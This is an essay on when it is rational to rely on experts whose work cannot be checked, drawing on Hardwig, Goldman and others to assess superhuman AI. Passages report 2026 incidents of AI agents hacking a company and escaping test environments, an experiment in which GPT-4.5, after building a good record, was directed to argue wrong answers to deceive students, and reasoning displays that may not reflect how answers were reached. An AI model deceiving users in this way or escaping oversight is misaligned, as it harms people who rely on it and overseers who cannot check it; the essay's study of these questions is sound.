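# Trust in experts whose work cannot be checked, as a precedent for superhuman AI

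## What does it mean to rely on an expert whose work you cannot check?

Epistemic dependence is believing something because another person or system has the evidence for it, without having that evidence oneself. Anyone who takes a prescribed drug or drives over a bridge depends in this way on the people who studied the drug or calculated the loads. The patient and the driver are laypeople, who lack the training to assess claims in pharmacology or structural engineering. A pharmacologist is also a layperson in structural engineering, since expertise in one field rarely helps in another. Laypeople must rely mostly on testimony, the philosophers' term for any statement offered as true that a hearer may believe on the speaker's word.

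Philosophers of knowledge worked on this question for a long time without computers in mind. It now matters for computers because AI may become superhuman, meaning that a system outperforms every human expert in a given field, though not necessarily in all fields. If such a system recommends a treatment or reports a discovery, perhaps no person will be able to follow its reasons. Some writers find this less alarming than it sounds, because people have always relied on advisers who know more than they do. How reassuring this precedent is depends on why it is rational to rely on human experts.

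### Good reasons at second hand

Hardwig (1985) gave an early answer, which philosophers still argue with, in *Epistemic Dependence*. He began by listing things he believed without having the evidence: that smoking causes lung cancer, that his car kept stalling because the carburettor needed rebuilding, that nuclear power plants were not safe enough. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them, because "intellect is too small and life too short."

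In Hardwig's account, person A has evidence for a proposition p, meaning anything that counts toward establishing that p is true, and person B has none. B may still have good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe p, and Hardwig held that this can be enough to make B's own belief in p rational. B's reasons are grounds for thinking that A has carried out whatever inquiry the question requires. That inquiry can be trivial, as when a service station attendant checks the oil and reports that it is fine. Nobody would call the attendant an expert, because expertise involves inquiry that has to be long and systematic.

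Hardwig deliberately did not define an expert as someone whose views are true, because it would then often be impossible, even for experts, to tell who the experts were. He relied instead on the claim that where sustained inquiry is necessary and effective for settling a question, someone who has done the inquiry is less likely to be wrong than someone who has not.

B can fall short of A in four ways, which get progressively worse:

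1. B has not carried out the inquiry that would supply the evidence for p.
2. B is not competent to carry it out, and perhaps could never become competent.
3. B cannot assess the merits of the evidence that A's inquiry produced.
4. B may not even understand that evidence, or how it supports p.

Someone who falls short only in the first way could in principle look at the evidence themselves. The other three make the dependence opaque, meaning that B could not check A's work even with plenty of time and full access to A's files. Hardwig considered himself to be in this position. He thought he could understand studies of how mass media affect voters but not judge whether they were any good. After what he described as a losing struggle with freshman calculus, he also doubted that he could ever possess the evidence for relativity.

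He nevertheless concluded that B's belief can be rational when all four conditions hold. He reasoned that in any complex culture, people collectively know far more than one person could find out. If second-hand belief were irrational, most of what people believe would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their culture learned more. This argument seems right as far as it goes. Because that result would be absurd, it must often be rational to rely on experts whose work one cannot check, but B cannot use the argument to identify which cases are rational.

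Hardwig rejected the common feeling that a responsible person should at least try to learn enough to judge. He traced it to Immanuel Kant's maxim that one should think for oneself, and he called it a romantic ideal. A talented person might escape dependence on any particular expert by studying the subject, but someone who tried this with every subject would end up with beliefs that were "relatively uninformed, unreliable, crude, untested", and so less rational than the beliefs they replaced. Hardwig did not think a little study was a sensible compromise either. A patient whose doctors disagree has a real problem, but in his view the patient cannot solve it by reading up on the illness and then making their own diagnosis. If the experts are divided and B cannot rank them, B should suspend belief or admit to choosing on some non-rational basis.

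The same reasoning limits what a layperson can do in an argument with an expert. The layperson may raise a devastating objection, but only someone with the expert's training can tell whether it is. So the layperson may have to accept that an objection is bad even though it still looks good to them.

Later philosophers have abandoned Hardwig's claim that B has no evidence for p at all, only evidence about A. In *Deference to Experts*, a survey of the debate, Worsnip reports that recent work considers Hardwig's notion of evidence too narrow, because a reliable person's assertion that p is itself evidence for p. The dispute matters little here. Hardwig himself remarked that most of his conclusions would follow as long as one granted that B's reasons depend logically on A's. The revised view keeps that dependence, because A's assertion is good evidence only if A is in fact reliable.

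### What holds the chain up

B often does not know A directly. For example, a patient asks a family doctor to name a good cardiologist, and the family doctor asks around. Hardwig extended his formula to such cases by adding a third person, C. C has good grounds for thinking that A's reasons for p are good, and B has good grounds for thinking that C has such grounds. These chains can be long, and they are useful because C can usually rank the candidates better than B can.

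He held that a sound chain of appeals to authority must end with someone who has the evidence. Nobody establishes a claim by investigating what other people believe about it. Suppose that every doctor in a town recommends the same surgeon because the other doctors do, and that none has ever seen the surgeon's results. Each recommendation looks like a reason to choose the surgeon, but none is based on evidence of the surgeon's skill.

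Hardwig also held that a layperson may sometimes refuse to defer to an expert on personal grounds, such as that the expert has a financial interest, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. He thought these charges carry far more weight when they come from a layperson than when they come from another expert. Experts can test each other's arguments, so they need not worry as much about bias or bad faith in their peers, because "they will be found out". A layperson can't test the argument and can only accept or reject the person who makes it.

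This is a factual claim, and Hardwig offered no figures for it. It is also in tension with other parts of the same paper. He wrote that scientists do not repeat each other's experiments unless the result is important and something about it seems fishy. He also took a field's horror at the discovery of a fraud as a sign of how much each researcher has built on work they never verified. Peers are able to detect a biased expert, but that does not establish how often they do.

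### A paper with 99 authors

Experts, like the public, rely on other experts whose work they cannot check, as Hardwig's main example was meant to show. It is a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors, which reported measurements of charmed particles, a short-lived kind of subatomic particle, at the Stanford Linear Accelerator. William Bugg, a co-author and professor of physics at the University of Tennessee, told Hardwig how the work had gone.

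The experiment was one of a series that cost perhaps $10 million. Building the equipment and improving the accelerator took about 50 person-years, and about 50 physicists then spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting data. The team split into five geographical groups to analyse it. Together they examined more than two million photographs, measured 300,000 interesting events, and found 47 in which a charmed particle had appeared. One group, which handled about a third of the data, alone spent about 60 person-years. The published article was three and a half pages long.

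No one person could have done this, and according to Bugg no single university or national laboratory could have either. Hardwig added that many co-authors on such an article "will not even know how a given number in the article was arrived at". The few who drafted the text prepared a version for the others to correct, and did not grasp the whole themselves. All 99 were experimentalists, so none could make the revisions to theory that the result might call for. Most theorists could not have run the experiment, and neither group could have designed and built the apparatus. Hardwig's description strongly implies that none of the 99 could vouch for everything in the paper from their own evidence, though he did not say so explicitly.

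Hardwig offered two answers to the question of who knows the result, and left the choice to the reader. The first is that a person may know something vicariously, without having the evidence for it or even fully understanding it. The second is that no individual may know it, only the community of physicists as a whole. The second answer preserves the old idea that knowing requires having the evidence, but denies that knowers are always individuals. On either answer, even the most careful science relies throughout on work that individual scientists cannot check, which is why the human precedent looks so encouraging to people thinking about AI.

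### Competence, honesty, trust and reliance

Hardwig's formula doesn't separate competence from honesty, and it helps to do so before applying it to machines. "A has good reasons to believe p" is a statement about A's competence. But B usually learns what A believes from what A chooses to say, and a competent adviser can lie. Uygun Tunç's *We Should Redefine Scientific Expertise* gives the example of Diederik Stapel, an eminent Dutch social psychologist. Stapel expertly worked out theories, derived predictions and designed whole experiments, then invented the data instead of running them. The affair became public in 2011 and led to the retraction of 59 papers. Because he knew which results the field's leading theories predicted, he fabricated those, and they aroused no suspicion. Uygun Tunç observes that he misled people more than someone ignorant of the field would have by making up numbers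 at random. Evidence of competence therefore cannot replace evidence of honesty, and the more competent a dishonest expert is, the harder the deception is to detect.

Trust also differs from reliance. To rely on something is to act on the expectation that it will behave in a certain way, and one can rely on almost anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* gives the example of an alarm clock, which can disappoint its owner by breaking but cannot betray anyone. The distinction goes back to Annette Baier's 1986 paper *Trust and Antitrust*. Kant's neighbours set their day by his famously regular habits, and Baier pointed out that they might have been disappointed if he had slept in, but would have had no cause to feel let down. On her view, trusting people means depending on their good will, and so being open to betrayal. Reliance can continue after trust is lost. After someone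 has poisoned food on a shop's shelves, a customer may no longer trust the people around her but still rely on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits to keep the food safe.

Most dealings with experts involve both trust and reliance. A patient counts on the doctor's good will, but also on the medical board, the malpractice lawyer and the doctor's concern for their reputation. Philosophers disagree about whether it is possible to trust an AI system in Baier's sense. The case for depending on AI is stronger when made in terms of reliance alone, because it then needs no assumption about whether a machine can have good will.

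### The argument from precedent

With these distinctions in hand, the argument that many people seem to have in mind when they compare AI with human experts can be set out in four steps:

1. It is often rational for laypeople to rely on experts whose work they cannot check.
2. What makes it rational is indirect evidence, that is, evidence about the expert and not about the matter in question.
3. People can obtain similar evidence about superhuman AI systems.
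4. Therefore it can be rational for people to rely on superhuman AI systems whose work they cannot check.

Hardwig supplies the first two premises, which anyone who goes to a doctor will find hard to reject. The philosopher Alvin Goldman later sorted the indirect evidence into five kinds, such as credentials and past record. The argument's conclusion is only that reliance can be rational, just as it can be rational to rely on a surgeon although some surgeons are dangerous. Nearly all the difficulty is in the third premise, particularly the word "similar".

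The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known statement of a conclusion like this one in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He considered machines that greatly exceed human performance in virtually every domain, and proposed what he called the principle of epistemic deference. He reasoned that a future superintelligence would occupy a superior vantage point, so its beliefs on most topics would probably be more likely than human beliefs to be true. He concluded, "We should therefore defer to the superintelligence's opinion whenever feasible." He applied the principle to the unusually hard problem of choosing which values to give such a machine. Because people may be mistaken about what they want or what is right, he suggested that they might delegate part of the thinking to something better at it.

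Bostrom argued that people should defer to a superintelligence because its beliefs would be better than theirs. The precedent of human experts supports this principle, although he did not rely on it. If a patient should defer to a doctor because the doctor knows more, then it seems arbitrary not to defer to a system that knows more than the doctor. But the principle concerns what the superintelligence believes, and people would have access only to what it tells them. The Stapel case shows how far what an expert says can differ from what he believes. Bostrom recognized this danger, and warned elsewhere in the same book that a superintelligence need not share any of the values people associate with wisdom, including benevolent concern for others. So the principle is plausible for a system already known to report its beliefs honestly, but it doesn't help people find out whether a given system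 does.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, compares AI to staff who are smarter than their boss. While he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he argued in a social media post, covered in The Decoder's *'Apex species'*, that debates about AI risk wrongly equate intelligence with dominance. Politicians and business leaders, he wrote, often have staff who are smarter than they are, but the leaders still make the decisions and most of the staff don't want to take over. He expected engineers to build AI on the model of "the supersmart-but-non-dominating staff member". At an Nvidia conference, he said people would be the boss of superintelligence, and Entrepreneur quotes him as saying, "I like working with people who are smarter than me." He repeated the point in an interview with James Manyika, a senior Google executive (LeCun and Manyika, 2026, *Learning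 Abstractions*). He described future AI as a staff of diligent research assistants who may be better at research than their human bosses, while the bosses still decide what the assistants work on.

LeCun's claim is about who gives the orders and Bostrom's is about what to believe, but in practice the first depends on the second. A minister who cannot judge an economic forecast decides on the basis of what the economists report, so slanted reports will lead to slanted decisions, however firmly the minister is in charge. Other economists, in universities, in banks and on the opposition's staff, protect the minister because they can read the same forecast and object to it. In the interview, LeCun also compares a scientist using AI to an adviser supervising a doctoral student. That comparison is reassuring because the adviser generally knows enough to spot what is wrong with the thesis, at least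 in the early years. But the adviser is an expert overseeing a beginner, so the case is no precedent for people overseeing a system that surpasses them.

LeCun also assumes that engineers will succeed in building the docile staff member. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, he told Forlini (2026) that a run of incidents in 2026, including one in July in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, were "totally preventable". He blamed poor human oversight and leaky test environments. He may be right about the causes, but an arrangement in which such failures repeatedly let AI agents escape is still some way from resembling a well-run ministry.

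The question is no longer about a remote future. In November 2026, a mathematician working with Anthropic's AI system Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the prime numbers. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, then declared that superintelligence was arriving and urged people not to hand control of society over to it. *La superintelligence est en train d'arriver* (Imperatrice, 2026) reports that LeCun was unimpressed and joked that an AI which still cannot drive is a funny sort of superintelligence. That is a fair remark about general intelligence, but dependence on work we cannot check arises one field at a time. A system that cannot drive might still produce mathematics or medical advice that no living person could assess.

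### When there is no second doctor

A patient cannot check a cardiologist's reasoning, but another cardiologist can. There may be no human who can check a superhuman system's reasoning, and this is the main way the comparison fails.

The key person in Hardwig's extended formula is C, who stands between the layperson, B, and the expert, A. Hardwig argued that laypeople can check experts only through other experts. Medical licensing examiners, journal referees and colleagues who would notice if a surgeon's patients kept dying are all in C's position, and can evaluate at least part of A's work on its merits. If A is better at the subject than every human, everyone is in B's position. Hardwig thought a charge of bias was much more serious coming from a layperson than from a peer. It would then be serious coming from anyone, because nobody would be in a position to discover that the expert was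 biased.

A cardiologist's licence is evidence of competence because someone who understood cardiology marked the examination. If the examiners had been unable to tell a right answer from a wrong one, the licence would look the same but would be very weak evidence. A defender of the precedent can reply that this makes no difference to the patient, who never sees the examiners at work and finds a cardiologist and a superhuman system equally opaque. That is true of the patient's experience, but the strength of the patient's evidence still depends on whether the examiners could judge the answers.

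Hardwig's example of the paper with 99 authors is a precedent for work that no single person can check in full, but not for work containing a step that no person can check at all. Nobody could check the whole paper, but each part had a physicist who could check it. One understood the detector, and another could go back to the photographs and measure the tracks again. The team divided the checking much as it had divided the labour, and before publication it met to argue over how it had analysed the data. Bugg also expected a rival group to measure the particles' lifespan by a better technique within three years.

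It is uncertain how often superhuman AI will produce work that no person can check. Some answers are hard to find but easy to check, just as anyone can confirm that a key opens a lock. People can also observe how a system performs on questions whose answers they learn by other means. Both provide indirect evidence, which may be enough to sustain the third premise of the argument from precedent, but neither replaces a colleague who reads the reasoning and objects. LeCun puts great weight on such colleagues in human science. In the interview with Manyika, he recalls ideas in company laboratories that rose through the hierarchy and looked amazing because no one challenged or verified them. He maintains that unpublished work is not research, since the people doing it can fool themselves. If no human can challenge an AI system's reasoning, only other AI systems could do so, and people would then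 need grounds for relying on those.

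## How can a layperson tell which expert to trust?

People who cannot check an adviser's work need another way to judge whether the adviser is any good. Hardwig wrote in 1991 that trust in experts has to be at least partly blind. Goldman, in *Experts* (2001), thought this went too far. He accepted that laypeople usually lack an expert's reasons for a conclusion, but argued that they can have their own reasons for thinking one expert's reasons are better than another's.

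The case that interested him was a layperson who has to choose between two apparent experts who disagree, and who has no time to become an expert. He compared it with a juror who hears two eyewitnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime. Without any opinion about who did it, the juror can still find out whether each witness was at the scene and how good their eyesight is. Goldman suggested five kinds of evidence that might do the same job for experts, and did not claim that the list was complete:

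1. the arguments the experts give for their own views and against each other's
2. the agreement of other experts
3. appraisals by people qualified to judge, including credentials
4. the experts' interests and biases
5. their past record

### Judging an argument you cannot follow

Goldman called a statement esoteric if a layperson cannot assess whether it is true, and exoteric if a layperson can. Most premises in an expert's argument are esoteric, and a layperson would also struggle to judge how strongly they support the conclusion. So expert arguments rarely give laypeople what Goldman called direct justification, which requires seeing for oneself that the premises are true and support the conclusion.

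Indirect justification requires less of the listener, who watches how the experts argue and infers which one knows more. Suppose one expert answers every piece of evidence her opponent offers, while he never answers hers. The listener cannot tell whether her answers are good, but the best explanation may be that she knows the subject better. Goldman considered this a real but inconclusive sign of expertise. He gave less weight to quick, smooth answers, because a skilled debater or a well-coached witness can give them without knowing much.

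In *Experts*, a handbook chapter on how laypeople can identify experts, Grundmann doubts that skill in argument is strong evidence of expertise, since a quack may argue as well as a real expert or better. His example is a German television debate from January 2019 about nitrogen oxides, which diesel engines emit. Germany's society of lung specialists had reviewed 400 papers and concluded that these gases harm old and sick people even below the legal limit. Dieter Köhler, a chest physician, replied in a paper that 113 others co-signed. He argued that smokers inhale vastly higher concentrations and would die within months if the society were right. On television he was quick and appealed to common sense, while his opponent, the epidemiologist Heinz-Erich Wichmann, was awkward and cited numbers and studies. Viewers came away confused but slightly favoring Köhler. Yet anyone could have learned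 from Wikipedia that Wichmann did research on nitrogen oxides and that most scientists in the field agreed with him, while Köhler had never worked on them.

AI systems make the problem worse because they can produce a fluent answer to almost any objection. Many also display step-by-step reasoning that may not match the process that produced the answer. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) argues that users take these displays as a sign of a mind that understands the subject and deserves deference. The paper does not test this claim experimentally, but it describes the same danger Goldman saw in the coached witness.

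### What is a second expert worth?

Goldman showed that whether a layperson should side with the view that more experts hold depends on how those experts came to agree.

Suppose a layperson thinks a hypothesis H is as likely to be true as false. An expert, X, then asserts H. X would assert H with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false, so she is four times as likely to assert it if it is true. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, the layperson multiplies the odds on H by four, from 1:1 to 4:1. The layperson's belief in H rises from 0.50 to 0.80.

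A second expert, Y, now asserts H too. The layperson multiplies the odds again, this time by the ratio of two probabilities:

P(Y asserts H, given that X does and H is true) ÷ P(Y asserts H, given that X does and H is false)

The size of this ratio depends on how Y's opinion is related to X's.

| Y's relation to X | Chance that Y agrees if H is true | Chance that Y agrees if H is false | Ratio | Odds on H | Belief in H |
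|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditionally independent | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 16:1 | 0.94 |
| Partly independent | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 6:1 | 0.86 |
| Echoes X | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 4:1 | 0.80 |

Two experts are conditionally independent if, once we know whether H is true, the opinion of one gives no information about the opinion of the other. In that case Y's opinion counts for as much as X's did. If Y is just as likely to agree with X when H is false as when it is true, Y's agreement adds nothing, and belief in H stays at 0.80. Goldman called such a person a non-discriminating reflector. His extreme example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, but Y could agree with X only 40% of the time and still add nothing, provided the rate is the same whether or not H is true.

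A thousand followers would therefore leave belief where the guru alone had put it. Similarly, three conditionally independent experts who assert H outweigh one equally reliable expert who denies it, even if a hundred people echo the denial. The three raise the odds of H to 64:1, and the lone expert and the hundred followers together reduce them to 16:1, a probability of 0.94. Goldman reached a similar conclusion about evolution. He would not advise a layperson to switch sides if creationists came to outnumber evolutionary biologists, because he thought creationists depended more heavily on their leaders' opinions.

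Goldman described two ways in which Y could be at least partly independent of X. Y may have reached H by a separate route, such as by running a different experiment. Or Y may have listened to X's reasons, looked for flaws that X had missed, and found none. Either way, Y had some chance of noticing if X was wrong. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that people may assume independence until they have evidence against it. Goldman disagreed, because two people in the same field have very often learned from the same third person. AI models that agree with one another raise the same difficulty if they learned from much the same data.

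Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, adds that scientists are supposed to depend on each other. A biologist accepts evolutionary theory partly on trust, and ignores some lines of research because her colleagues have given up on them. Too much dependence is groupthink, which climate contrarians accuse climate scientists of. The right amount differs from field to field, and Levy thinks only someone with detailed knowledge of a field can tell whether its members have exceeded it.

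Except in borderline cases, a layperson does not need to know the ratio exactly. Ten more experts who each multiplied the odds by only 1.5 would raise the layperson's belief above 0.99. So a broad consensus can be strong evidence even among people who influence each other a good deal. The calculation fails if the experts all share one source of error, because each new expert then multiplies the odds by a number close to 1. It also fails if they share a reason to mislead.

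### Credentials and conflicts of interest

Goldman treated credentials as another form of agreement, because examiners certify trainees who have mastered the methods and accept the propositions that the examiners consider fundamental. On this view, a college of astrologers could also issue diplomas. In their encyclopedia entry *Experts*, Eder and Brössel think this undervalues some credentials. A researcher generally earns a doctorate or a journal publication by using evidence or argument to convince other experts of something new, so these credentials partly reflect a record of achievement. But they are evidence for a layperson only to the extent that examiners and referees can recognise bad work.

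Credentials are most useful when the gap between two experts is wide, as it was between Wichmann and Köhler on nitrogen oxides. They help much less in lasting disputes, because both sides usually have them. Levy's examples include the physicist Frederick Seitz, a president of the US National Academy of Sciences who became an ally of the campaign against climate science. Grundmann mentions Peter Duesberg, a famous virologist who later denied that a virus causes AIDS. Duesberg's credentials were evidence that he knew virology, but they could not show whether he was applying that knowledge well to AIDS.

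Information about experts' interests is often easier for a layperson to get. Under Goldman's rule, if one expert is clearly biased, the other is not, and there is nothing else to go on, the layperson should trust the unbiased one more. He cites a 1999 study by Friedberg and colleagues of published economic analyses of new cancer drugs. They found that 38% of the analyses funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. This gives a layperson good reason to discount a favourable study funded by a company, though it does not prove that anyone distorted a result, since companies may choose to fund studies of the drugs they expect to do well.

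Bias that runs through a whole field is harder to detect. Goldman observed that researchers who compete for funding may all exaggerate the strength of their evidence to outsiders, so a layperson who asks a second researcher will hear the same exaggeration. Levy points out that both sides in a long dispute accuse each other of having vested interests. Climate contrarians, for example, correctly say that scientists need grants and the approval of their colleagues. Levy thinks the pressures on the two sides are unequal, but that a layperson would struggle to show this. The tobacco industry made the problem worse by funding sound research into real but rare causes of lung cancer other than smoking.

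### Predictions that anyone can check

Goldman thought an expert's past record might be a layperson's best evidence. He argued that laypeople can judge that record without knowing the field, because a statement that only experts can check at one time (an "esoteric" statement) may be one that anyone can check later (an "exoteric" one). His example is the prediction that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. In 2001 only someone with astronomical training could say whether it was true, but on the day itself anyone standing in a street in Santa Fe will know. If an astronomer makes many such predictions and they keep turning out true, people who know no astronomy can infer that she has some way of knowing these things that they lack.

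Laypeople can judge repairs and cures by their results. A car owner who doesn't know how to fix an engine can still tell whether it now runs. Many of these successes are very hard to achieve by luck. A doctor chooses among tens of thousands of medicines, and the engineers who first landed a spacecraft on the moon had to find a workable series of steps among countless possible ones. Goldman argued that once laypeople have confirmed some experts in this way, they can reasonably trust the people those experts train and recommend.

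Laypeople cannot always use this method. Goldman himself notes that a juror cannot leave the courtroom to research the expert witnesses' records. Grundmann adds that mathematicians, historians and philosophers do not make predictions of this kind, and that many scientific predictions come true only in laboratories, where laypeople could not interpret the results. Eder and Brössel reply that a record can also include proofs, new data and better methods. Including these makes records more useful to other experts, but it doesn't help a layperson who cannot tell a good proof from a bad one.

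A good outcome may not show that an expert's advice was necessary. In Levy's example, a mechanic replaces a customer's brake pads. If the new pads work, the customer has evidence that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but almost none that the old ones needed replacing, because the customer does not know what would have happened if they had been left in. The same is true of much expert advice. A patient who takes a preventive drug and stays well does not learn whether the drug was necessary.

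### Anderson's criteria

*Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (Anderson, 2011) turns considerations like these into a checklist for citizens. Anderson worried that voters cannot evaluate the science behind public policy, and wanted to show that they can at least judge which scientists to trust. She assumed only that they have a high-school education, web access and a willingness to look at the first few results of a simple search.

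In her account, a citizen asks whether the people making a claim are expert, honest and epistemically responsible. She ranks expertise on eight levels, with laypeople at the bottom, scientists from other fields in the middle, and the field's leading researchers at the top. The weight of a person's testimony rises most steeply over the top three levels, which start with people who regularly publish research in the field. Signs of dishonesty include conflicts of interest, past plagiarism or faked data, quotations out of context, and persistent misrepresentation of opponents.

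Epistemic responsibility means answering to other people who know the subject. Scientists fail this test if they refuse to share data for no good reason, take their ideas to the press before showing them to their peers, promote theories that even the public knows to be baseless, or keep repeating a publicly refuted claim without responding to the refutation. Anderson calls this last failure dialogic irrationality. Her example is a person who says that no fossils show a transition between species. A palaeontologist answers with a series of fossils that runs from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, and the person just repeats the claim. A listener who knows nothing about whales can see that this is not a reply. But the test misses anyone who invents a reply. Anderson concedes that it would not have caught the person if he had answered, wrongly, that two of the animals in the series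 were reptiles.

The last step is to ask whether the trustworthy experts agree. The citizen should suspend judgment if they do not, and otherwise accept the consensus despite a handful of dissenters or an occasional case of fraud. Anderson tried this out on global warming, starting from Wikipedia. She quickly reached the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which gave a chance of at least 90% that human activity had caused most of the warming. She also found Naomi Oreskes's 2004 survey of research papers, in which 75% of the papers endorsed or assumed human-caused warming, 25% took no position, and none rejected it.

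The exercise took only a few clicks, yet many Americans did not believe the scientists' consensus. Anderson thought people were able to use the criteria but not inclined to. She blamed irresponsible news media, social circles divided by party, and a tendency to distrust experts whose findings conflict with one's values.

### Does it take an expert to use the criteria?

Levy believes that people on both sides of such disputes already use the criteria, but that using them well enough to settle a dispute would require the expertise laypeople lack. Philosophers call it epistemic trespassing when an expert judges a question outside their field, and they regard such judgments as unreliable. In Levy's view, a layperson who judges whether a consensus is independent enough, or whether a source of funding is corrupting, is also trespassing, with even less preparation.

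Levy argues that the criteria extend trust people already have. People who trust the major universities and newspapers will trust the experts those institutions endorse, while people who trust different institutions will check credentials just as carefully and end up trusting different experts. Anderson's own search works for a reader who is prepared to believe Wikipedia, the Intergovernmental Panel and the peer-reviewed journals, but not for one who thinks all three are captured. Levy therefore advises philosophers to stop coaching laypeople. He would prefer to change the environment so that reliable sources are the ones people see and trust most.

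How much this weakens Goldman's account depends on what he was claiming. Levy reads him as offering a backstop that could show why one layperson trusts well and another badly, even in a bitter dispute. Goldman did want to show that trust in experts need not be blind, but he said that his criteria provide no algorithm, that laypeople will only occasionally know both experts' records, and that his conclusion was "a cause for neither elation nor gloom". That conclusion holds if the criteria sometimes give a layperson good reason to trust one expert over the other.

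Track records can help a layperson judge experts, at least where the outcome is plain to see. It takes no expertise to notice that the sun has gone dark on the predicted day. Levy largely agrees. He accepts that records can help in choosing between two mechanics, but remarks that where a record is easy to read, the dispute will already be over. The criteria for choosing experts therefore seem weak in the disputes that make the news because the disputes they could settle have already been resolved, which doesn't show that they fail everywhere. Predictions of visible events such as eclipses can also help people who grew up trusting the wrong institutions, because they can see the outcome for themselves.

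Levy's objection still shows that this foundation is narrow. People have seen a few repairs, cures and forecasts succeed, but they know of most other records only from people they trust. Nearly all their confidence in experts comes from extending trust from one person or institution to another, which requires that the people making the recommendations be competent. If no human is competent to recommend a superhuman system, laypeople have much less to go on beyond the results they can see for themselves.

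### The cues people go by

Laypeople judging advice respond to some cues that have nothing to do with accuracy. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) gave 285 American adults financial advice in three styles, those of an AI assistant, a certified financial planner and a member of an online forum. The facts, figures and recommendation were the same in each. Participants rated the planner's style above the AI style on nine of ten measures. The differences were small to moderate, with d between 0.20 and 0.47, where d is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. For willingness to rely on the advice, d was 0.23. The preference remained when the researchers removed all labels. Participants also rated AI-style advice higher in overall quality when a label attributed it to an expert than when it had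 no label (d = 0.47). They were rating short texts, not making decisions about real money, but they were clearly responding to something other than the substance of the advice.

*Label Over Logic?* (2026) studied how people judge arguments that may contain fallacies. Participants rated their trust 0.76 points higher when the label named a human author than when it named an AI.

In *Show me the evidence* (2026), about 200 people checked factual claims with an AI system's help. Whether the system explained its verdict, explained its uncertainty or gave no explanation made no detectable difference to their trust or confidence. The certainty the system expressed did affect their confidence, but only slightly, moving it from about 5.6 to 5.9 on a seven-point scale. It accounted for about 12% of the variance in confidence that other factors left unexplained, compared with 3% for whether the advice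 was correct.

People are also slow to give an AI system credit for catching mistakes. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people planned a course timetable with a human adviser. In some versions the adviser overlooked a problem, and in some of those an AI assistant visibly caught it. Every participant ended up with a valid timetable. Those who saw an error trusted the adviser less and were less willing to use the adviser again, but seeing the AI correct the error did not make them trust the AI more. That may have been reasonable, since they had seen it make only one correction.

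*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of arguments and past record. Students answered 30 hard questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with an adviser, the language model GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. For each student, it was either always right, right half the time, or always wrong in the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student.

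The 123 students in the first experiment learned the correct answer after each conversation with an adviser. On the fifth question, which they felt unsure about, 95% came to agree with the adviser if it had been right on all four earlier questions, 80% if it had been right on half of them, and 61% if it had been wrong on all of them. The second experiment, with 128 students, was identical except that nobody told them the correct answers. The figures were then 90%, 88% and 89%, so the adviser's record made almost no difference. This strongly supports Goldman's view that a record helps laypeople only once the answers have become exoteric, meaning that laypeople can tell whether they are right.

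The students could learn something from the arguments themselves only when they already had firm opinions. In the first conversation, about a question they felt sure of, an adviser that disagreed with them persuaded them 84% of the time when it was right and 57% of the time when it was wrong. On questions they felt unsure about, where people usually need advice, true answers were no more persuasive than false ones.

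A third experiment, with 420 students, shows how a good record can mislead. This time the adviser argued for the wrong answer on the fifth question, which the student had already answered correctly and with great confidence. Among students who had discussed the questions with the adviser and received feedback, 67% gave up their correct answer if the adviser had been right four times before, compared with 21% if it had been wrong four times. Without feedback the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The students with feedback had reasoned much as Goldman recommends. They had seen real evidence that the adviser was competent, but on the fifth question it used that competence to deceive them.

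In a fourth experiment, students followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time. The human advisers were other participants, not experts, so this does not conflict with the preference for a financial planner's style. Jones and colleagues also asked students in the first experiment why their adviser had been wrong. Students whose adviser had always been wrong could tell from its record that it was unreliable, but they rated honest error and deliberate deception about equally likely, at 5.7 and 5.9 on a seven-point scale, even though the wrong answers were deliberate.

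## How often do credentials and peer review catch bad expert work?

Laypeople learn about most experts from other experts, who grade licensing exams, review papers and, if Hardwig was right, catch colleagues who act in bad faith. He gave no figures for how well they do this. Researchers have since measured how well some of these safeguards work, and the results vary considerably between them.

### Errors planted on purpose

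Nobody can normally say what share of a paper's errors its reviewers missed, because nobody has a complete list of the errors. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, got around this by inserting nine major and five minor methodological errors into each of three papers, which they sent to 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a general medical journal. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article critical of peer review, the papers had been accepted for publication before the researchers added the errors, and between 418 and 522 reviewers assessed each one.

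On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper. The researchers then trained some reviewers face to face, gave others a self-teaching package and gave a control group no training. Training made little difference, and the averages for the second and third papers were 2.71 and 3.0. Reviewers most often caught biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments that can make a useless drug look effective. Over 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper had spotted this error, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not reject it.

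Journals usually ask more than one reviewer. If each had an independent 29% chance of spotting each error, three reviewers would together find about 64% of the errors, or nearly six of the nine. The real figure is probably lower, because some errors are harder to see and reviewers will tend to miss the same ones. But a reviewer may stop looking after finding two fatal errors, so one who misses six errors may still recommend rejecting the paper.

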